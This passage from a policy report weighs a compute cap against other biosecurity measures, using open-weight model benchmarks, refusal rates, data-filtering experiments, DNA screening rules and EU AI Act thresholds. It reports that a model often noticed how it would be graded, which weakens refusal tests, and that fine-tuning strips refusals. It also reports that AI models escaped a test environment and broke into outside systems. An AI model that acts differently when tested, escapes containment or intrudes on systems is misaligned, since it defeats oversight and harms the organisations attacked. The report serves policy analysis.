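| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 14 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 49.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31 | 60 | 61 (Beam) | 55.7 |

Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Spark on all three tests with results for both. The margins are small, and the two companies may have used different versions of the tests (Reflection left out virology questions with images), so it is safer to call the models roughly equal. Anyone can now download a model that does about as well on these tests as one that Meta treated as high risk.

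DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the virology test and 38.2% on World-Class Biology, where GLM-5.3 scored 37.5%. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether MiMo-V2.6-Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro can help with biological or chemical weapons. Government institutes have focused on other subjects. The British and American AI institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking. The American institute's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, according to NIST.

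Kimi K3 looks less impressive on practical computer work in biology. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it analysed biological data about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, although its coding scores were closer to those of newer models. In about 61% of its attempts, its written reasoning mentioned how the task was set up or would be graded, sometimes when there was no grader. These attempts tended to score lower, so the habit probably did not inflate LatchBio's results. But it makes refusal tests harder to trust, because a model that recognises a safety test may refuse a request it would otherwise grant.

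Most open-weight models refuse only a minority of high-risk biology requests. Of the 398 such requests in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the DeepSeek models each refused 35.9% or fewer. The closed model Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Anyone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

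Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros in the results fit that conclusion, but the trial had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much help either model added. A novice planning a real attack would also have more time than the trial's five hours. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

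### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but that figure comes from hacking tasks and cannot be applied to biology.

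The gap varies widely by subject. On one hacking benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on written virology questions, within the 55% to 61% range that Hindustan Times gives for leading 2026 models, though the questions may have differed. SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5, a closed model, was the best or among the best on its written biology tests.

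LatchBio's comparison suggests that downloadable models trail closed ones by roughly five months in computer work in biology, based on the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. This estimate comes from only one pair of models, and analysing data is very different from making a weapon.

A lag of four or five months would leave governments little time to react to a closed model. If a government began an eight-month trial like Active Site's when the closed model came out and waited for the results before imposing a cap, an equally capable open-weight model would probably be available before the trial ended. At the general rate, an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought had probably crossed its CB-1 threshold, would have arrived by the autumn of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an obvious candidate, so the lack of a published biology test for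 it is a serious gap.

### What the marginal test measures

The marginal test measures a model's marginal uplift, and these invented figures show how it applies to a cap.

| What an untrained attacker uses | Chance of success | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 1% | 10 |
| The best open-weight model | 3% | 30 |
| A new frontier model | 4% | 40 |

If a cap removed only the frontier model, attackers would switch to the open-weight one and succeed 3% of the time. The cap would therefore lower their success rate by one percentage point, or 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, rather than by the three points the frontier model seems to add.

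Safeguards could further reduce the benefit of a cap. If the frontier model's filters stopped nine attackers in ten, and those nine used the open-weight model instead, the overall success rate would be 3.1%. A cap would then lower that rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Real filters may stop fewer attackers, since few of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had apparent trouble with them, but companies can tighten filters after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on SecureBio's high-risk requests rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added a stricter filter around the model.

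This arithmetic assumes that the success rate with the best open-weight model stays at 3%. If new open-weight releases would raise that rate to 9% over three years without a cap, and a cap would hold it at 3%, the cap would prevent a six-point increase. The marginal test was designed for a decision about one release by one developer, whereas a cap would restrict every later model from every developer. A government should therefore compare the open-weight models that would exist in a few years with and without a cap.

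### From the 2024 debate to company policies

Early arguments used search engines as the baseline. According to Transformer, sceptics doubted that a chatbot could tell an attacker anything a web search could not. In early 2024, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani turned this comparison into a general framework for judging open-weight models. They argued that critics should show how much risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and found that the studies then available were too weak to show this for biological weapons. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a similar comparison and recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them.

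Companies then adopted versions of the test. The policies studied in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* require stronger safeguards once a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Some companies define that level partly by comparison with what is already available. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta starts by choosing comparable models as a reference class. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss on both absolute and marginal risk.

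Reflection relies on the comparison more heavily. It rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, which under its policy means that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could receive that rating and still give an attacker considerable help, if those models gave as much.

Some policies also allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's April 2025 policy has a similar clause, which requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the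 adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm.

These clauses make some sense for a single company. If an equally capable model is available without filters, blocking biologists' questions on a closed model slows their work and protects few people. But when every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. A cap that bound all developers would remove that excuse, which is an argument for a treaty over voluntary policies.

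Moonshot applies a looser comparison to hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so an open-weight model could match the best of them and still meet that standard. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on an internal test from 90.5% to 81.0%, though the model still did better than its predecessor.

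### How a rising baseline can excuse each step

Beam led the 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but only by 0.3 points, so Reflection could truthfully say that releasing Beam would change little. Now that Beam is available, the next developer can compare its own model with it. If ten releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, they would raise it by five points in total, even though each developer could call its own contribution minor.

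A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the full increase since then, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may become too rigid as circumstances change. In the invented example, a government using only the fixed baseline would see a gain of three points and might ban a frontier model at great cost, even though the ban would prevent only one of those points.

Governments could use both figures. The total gain since a fixed year indicates how serious the danger has become, and the marginal gain indicates how much of it they could avoid by preventing one more model. If the total is large but the marginal gain is small, governments would need measures that work against models people already have, such as stronger checks on suppliers of biological materials.

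*Beyond the Binary* proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, rather than on precedent. Under this rule, a developer could not justify a release just by pointing to an equally risky model from someone else.

### Too late for novices, or in time for the next release?

Critics of a cap can argue that it now comes too late to stop AI from helping novices. Kimi K3 beats experts on written tests of practical virology, refuses few dangerous requests, and cannot be withdrawn. This argument is strong if Kimi K3 substantially helps novices in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that it does. If it helps them little, models may not yet have reached the dangerous level, and a cap could still arrive in time. A critic cannot consistently argue both that AI gives novices little help and that downloadable models already give them dangerous help.

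Supporters reply that a cap would stop the next, stronger open-weight release. That depends on how high the cap is and what counts towards it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. A cap on main training runs, introduced after Kimi K3's release, would not have stopped K3.1 Pro. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training might have, if Moonshot used more than that.

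Beam shows how low a ceiling on main runs would have to be. It has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection first trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Beam's first training stage used almost the same amount of compute as DeepSeek-V3, and a cap of 10^25 FLOP on main runs would allow it. Reflection then used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If every chip ran throughout at the rate DeepSeek achieved on its older chips, this stage took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much as the first. The total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the cap. The true figure could be well above or below this, because GB300s are faster but reinforcement learning often uses chips inefficiently. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow Beam either way.

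Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the United States has tried to slow them by restricting their access to chips. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule requiring licences for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier training. In its model, each tenth of that rented capacity the rule removes would put the growth of China's frontier compute a little over a month behind by the end of 2028.

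Stopping half of it would therefore gain five or six months. The delay in ability would probably be shorter, because distillation helps developers who are behind. ChinaTalk also doubts that the US government will enforce the rule consistently.

Preventing open-weight releases could also work against the treaty drafters' main aim. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open-weight models, up to a certain level of ability, reduce the risk of an AI takeover by letting people outside the companies do safety research and by raising public awareness of what AI can do, though it acknowledges that they may also speed up AI research in general. Someone who worries more about superintelligence than about weapons might therefore welcome an open-weight release that a weapons-based cap would prevent.

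## The Deep Ignorance experiment: filtering data and other safeguards in place of a cap

Removing hazardous text from training data might keep a model from learning about biological weapons, however much compute its developer used. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, tested this idea with the UK's AI Security Institute in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models of the same size on the same number of tokens, some with the hazardous text and some without it. The models used the same training compute, so any difference in what they learned came from the data.

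### Filtering 550 billion tokens

The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms, and about 92% contained too few to need further review. The team built a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to identify which of the remaining documents were actually about hazardous topics. Running it took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

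O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This was a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter used the classifier in a final stage that included more scientific text. The word search flagged 9% of the documents in that stage, but the classifier labelled nearly half of those harmless, so the filter removed about 5%.

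Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 145 times less than DeepSeek-V3's compute.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. The first dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The second did not present the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

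The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores further.

Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because those subjects overlap with the removed text. A filtered model would probably be worse at both, and nobody measured how much that would hinder doctors or vaccine researchers.

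### Fine-tuning and supplied text

Fine-tuning usually removes earlier safeguards for open-weight models within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the hazardous topics. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same training.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, perhaps $100 of rented computing, so a real attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but expect good training text to be scarcer than chips. The text collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including the test questions, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise to make. A state programme could fund such a collection, so filtering mainly defends against people with less money and knowledge.

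The researchers then gave the models 1,000 new questions, with or without a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped every attack the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the hazardous text could read it without a model's help. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because AI gave no advantage in the virology exercise for which everyone had the key paper. But the novices in the Active Site trial had access to the whole web and still often chose the wrong DNA. A model that could read the right paper and explain it correctly would have helped them, and filtering doesn't make a model worse at either task.

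### Evidence from larger models

Anthropic reported its own filtering experiment in August 2025. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data cut a model's lead over random guessing on questions about those weapons by about a third, with little effect on other tasks. The effect was much weaker than in Deep Ignorance, where filtered models scored around chance level, though the two experiments used different tests.

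OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data. When it then fine-tuned the model the way an attacker might, the model still did about as well as o3 on biology. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the filter had little effect or kept the model from doing much better. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

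Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this had only a modest effect on the model's hacking score. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so it is probably harder to filter out than facts about particular biological viruses.

### Controlling biological data at the source

Filtering protects the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the most sensitive data before any developer can get it. The proposal, which mainly concerns biological models, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

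| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus |
| 2 | How animal viruses behave, including whether they can cross into new species |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment |
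| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form |

Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. At higher levels, data holders would check who wanted access and log what users did with the data. For especially sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records. A model trained on high-hazard data on the secure computer would have to stay on it.

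There is good evidence that training data affects what biological models can do. Leaving virus data out of training made both Evo 2 and ESM3 worse at tasks involving viruses. When a group that included some of the proposal's authors later trained Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect people, the model's predictions about such viruses improved. Extra training of this kind can use far less compute than any cap would restrict, so controlling the data is the more promising approach here.

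The proposal covers newly created data, however, and many virus genomes are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need laboratory measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if large amounts of sequence data turned out to be enough. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any virus causing a significant outbreak, because quick sharing helps doctors and health officials respond.

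### Refusals, classifiers and vetted users

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also train it to refuse dangerous requests, use classifiers to screen requests and answers, and reserve some abilities for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. None of these safeguards works every time, and determined people sometimes get past them.

Classifiers also block legitimate users. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, ten of them from would-be attackers. A classifier that caught 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones would stop nearly all ten, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless requests.

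SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures both kinds of error with 542 requests written by specialists. Some requests concern topics so dangerous that models should refuse to answer. Others concern risky research that models should discuss only with verified scientists. The rest are harmless, though many are close to the boundary. The table shows how two models' results changed between early October and early November 2026. A harmless request counts as blocked if the model did not answer it.

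| Model | Date | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 43.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 1% to 3% |

In late October, Opus 5.5 was blocking well over half of SecureBio's harmless requests. A week later, it blocked about a third fewer of them and still refused almost as many hazardous requests, so some of the earlier blocking had added very little safety. It probably blocks everyday biology questions far less often, because SecureBio chose many of the harmless requests for their closeness to dangerous topics.

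SecureBio attributes the changes in both models to the systems around them, which a company can adjust without retraining. Anthropic adjusted its systems to reduce errors, but a company can weaken its protection just as quickly. Grok 4.7 refused noticeably fewer hazardous requests after a month, and users could not have known without outside testing.

Vetting could spare legitimate scientists some of these blocks. The Frontier Model Forum has described identity checks as experimental or proposed, and warns that they raise privacy concerns and may exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. They also do little to stop scientists with genuine credentials and bad intentions. At least some of the people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists, and an institutional email address would not have revealed what their research was for.

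### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies can check each order against sequences from dangerous organisms and confirm who is buying. The checks work the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening DNA and RNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and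 Technology will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

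It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the rules to the whole market, and they have unusually broad support, including from major American DNA companies. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a similar call for mandatory screening from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials.

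Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the many synthesisers already in use. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

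Other countries could adopt screening without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may comply with American rules to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. A compute cap lacks this commercial incentive, since a developer outside the agreement would gain an advantage by ignoring the cap.

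DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent for them is the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on listed chemicals, which already exist independently of AI.

### RAND's case for several layers

RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, published a strategy in August that combines nine such measures. RAND's summary of them doesn't include a limit on training compute. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends the screening of biological products and customers. Two are meant to detect signs of misuse, partly by sharing warnings among companies and governments. The last three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, a rapid response to outbreaks and better ways of identifying who was responsible.

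RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) sets out a strategy for extreme events. Lead author Steph Guerra discusses attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic and argues that no single measure is reliable enough to stop them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND considered six types of attacker, from lone individuals to a state with science close to America's. A lack of materials or information might stop an individual, but a state could usually get both, so RAND would rely more on convincing the state's leaders that an attack would fail or be traced to them.

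Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker must get past four measures, and each stops 65% of attackers. If the failures were independent, about 1.5% would get past all four. But suppose 90% of attackers are novices and 10% are experts, and each measure stops 70% of the novices but only 20% of the experts. Each measure still stops 65% of attackers overall, yet nearly 5% now get past all four, and about 85% of those are experts. Measures that all work best on novices therefore protect much less than they would if their failures were independent, which supports RAND's inclusion of detection and deterrence.

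### How the alternatives compare with a cap

| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Works on open weights? | Needs a treaty? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Novices | Yes, if the developer filters before training | Only to bind developers everywhere | Probably weaker help with virology |
| Biological data controls | People without their own source of the data | Yes, for models not yet trained | No, but the main data holders must cooperate | Applications and monitoring for some virus researchers |
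| Refusals and classifiers | Novices | No, users can remove them | No | Blocked questions, mostly in biology |
| Vetted access | People without credentials | No | No | Paperwork and less privacy |
| DNA screening | People who have to buy DNA | Yes, whatever model they used | No, though it needs wide adoption | Identity checks and some delayed orders |
| Compute cap | People who need a stronger model than those already available | Yes, for future models above the ceiling | Yes | Weaker new models for every purpose |

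Most of the alternatives affect a small group of people who work with biology, while a cap affects everyone who would have used a better model. Most can also begin in one country. RAND cautions that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone, but they would still do some good. A purely American cap, however, would leave Chinese developers free to release stronger models.

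### What a cap could add

Unlike a cap, filtering and refusals depend on developers being careful, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that was released carelessly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing such models, and most met none. Governments could make filtering compulsory, but inspectors would then have to judge the contents of trillions of tokens, which is harder than counting chips to enforce a cap, at least at large sites.

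A cap could also limit dangers that nobody has thought to filter. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of apparently harmless text. A model that reasons well enough might work out what its developer removed or, like the filtered models, use a paper supplied to it by an attacker. General reasoning improves with training compute, so a cap would limit these abilities even when a filter had missed them. Unlike DNA screening, it would also cover chemical weapons.

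A cap could also give the other measures time to take effect. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest parts of RAND's plan need more than four years, and privately funded buyers of DNA will remain outside the American rules unless Congress acts. In the earlier example of a cap at today's largest run, efficiency gains limited the delay to ten months to two and a half years. That is too short for all of RAND's plan, but long enough for the new DNA policy to take full effect and possibly for Congress to extend it to privately funded buyers.

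Together these arguments make a reasonable case for a temporary cap near the frontier, followed quickly by the other measures. The case is much weaker for a permanent cap or one far below existing models, because attackers could go on using Kimi K3 and everything else they had already downloaded. The case also depends on how well filtering works as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues call for research on this because their own models were too small to show it. Developers could train filtered models of increasing size and test whether the larger ones recover the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. If they do, filtering will fail just as models become most capable, and a compute cap would be hard to replace. Otherwise, governments could exempt filtered models from the cap. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would already examine the training data of every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

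## The EU's 10^25 FLOP line: how many developers and models a cap would cover

A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have prohibited about 33 of the models that developers had announced by mid-2025. The European Union already has a legal threshold at that level, but developers who exceed it take on extra duties and can still go ahead. The EU's rules show how a regulator might count compute, and public lists of models show roughly how many developers a ban at that level would affect.

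### What happens at the EU's line

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify these mainly by whether they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Chess programs, weather models and Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, would normally fall outside the rules however much compute their training took.

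The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, because it treats such models as among the most advanced. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which usually means the notice is due before training starts. The developer also has testing and reporting duties and must protect the model against theft, but it doesn't need permission to train it.

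A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. It can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves.

The duties apply only to models supplied in the EU. The definition excludes research prototypes that never reach the market, and a foreign developer can avoid the rules by keeping its model out of the EU. An international cap on training would cover both cases.

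### How the Commission counts compute

The Commission's total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the computation a developer uses to generate private training text. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Operations count equally at any numerical precision. The total excludes computation for safety tests, failed experiments and AI-written text that is already public.

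The guidelines treat distillation much more leniently than Aguirre's proposal, which would add the teacher model's training compute to the student's. The Commission counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, and only if those answers are private. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates 20 billion tokens for a student. At two operations per parameter for each token, that adds about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to the student's total. If the teacher was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Aguirre's rule would add more than ten thousand times as much.

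Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes legally responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss, that threshold is at least 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The million-dollar attack that OpenAI imagined on the model would have used less, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Such a high threshold is tolerable in a rule about who files paperwork, but a treaty against weapons could not use it, because fine-tuning with far less compute can remove a model's refusals.

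A ban would also need a stricter measurement standard. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. Reflection's Beam model used roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so an error of 30% could put its estimate on either side of the line.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

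The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has so far sent formal requests for information, the first of them in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The duty to publish a summary starts at the lower line of 10^23 FLOP, so the number of companies is weak evidence of how many have passed 10^25.

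According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

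It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt it, because the models were still in testing, while a Commission official thinks the Act could apply if an escape affected the European market. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

The incidents involved hacking, but they are relevant to any compute cap because a cap has to work during training, before the disputed tests. A regulator that learns of some escapes from newspapers would be unlikely to notice an undeclared training run unless it also had inspectors or information from chip suppliers.

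### 33 models from 12 developers

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported in 2025 that developers had trained more than 30 models on the scale of GPT-4. In its detailed list, Epoch AI names 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks took less but cannot rule out. The table groups the 33 by the developer's country.

| Country | Developers and number of models | Total |
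|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 | 26 |
| China | Zhipu 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 | 4 |
| France | Mistral 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco 1 | 1 |

An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore have covered 30 of the 33 models. Six models were trained with between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and their developers could have complied with a cap by using slightly less compute. Excluding those six models removes Inflection, Huawei and Aramco from the list and leaves nine developers.

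The 33 models may have come from fewer than 33 large training runs. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, so they may share a main run with another model on the list. Epoch also included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training. A cap limits training runs, whereas the EU regulates models on the market, so the totals for the same companies could differ.

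In November 2026, Epoch's list still contained no models released after mid-2025, so it omitted newer ones such as Kimi K3, Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of its 33 entries had no compute estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and the hardware their developers owned.

Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's separate estimate puts Grok 4 above that threshold too, making three models from two developers.

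Epoch gives no count of models above 10^24 FLOP, but its other figures allow a guess. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it listed above 10^25. If the count fell by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, about 100 models would have been above 10^24. The true figure is probably higher, because the count falls faster near the frontier. At least four more developers had passed 10^24 by then, bringing the total to at least 16: DeepSeek, Alibaba, EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2.

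More countries have produced models at lower compute levels. Over half of the models above 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's data came from the United States and a quarter from China, but the European Union had produced 45 and Britain 41.

### What public counts miss

These lists include only public models, so they leave out models that a company uses only internally and any that a government trains in secret. This is a serious omission for a treaty against weapons, because a state that wanted a model for a weapons programme would have no reason to announce it.

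Lists of "notable" models also miss many ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP met Epoch's criteria for notability, such as heavy use or record performance. Only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch expects such lists to miss far fewer models near the frontier, where a large run usually attracts attention.

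The EU's notifications could eventually provide better numbers, since developers must report their compute to two significant figures and explain how they worked it out. But the notifications would not cover models outside the EU market.

### How quickly the numbers may grow

Epoch first forecasts the size of the largest training run each year from spending, the price of computation and how long a run lasts. It assumes that other runs will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, then multiplies this distribution by the expected number of notable models. In the central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year.

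| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by | Central forecast |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | About 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | Over 200 |

On these figures, developers would produce about one such model a week during 2027. Every model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25, so the total number of models above the EU's line should be well over 80 by 2028.

The forecast is uncertain, ranging from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from about 60 to 500 for 2030. Developers disclose so little that the central figure of 10 models by 2026 is already hard to check against the three models with published compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also assumes that regulation won't affect the number of models, so the forecast estimates how many runs a cap would have to prevent but doesn't account for developers who would plan around the cap.

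The number of models above a fixed line has grown like this before. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably crossed it. A regulator that keeps the line fixed needs more staff every year, but raising it to keep the workload steady lets more capable models through. A cap meant to prevent help with weapons would instead have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

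### The price of entry

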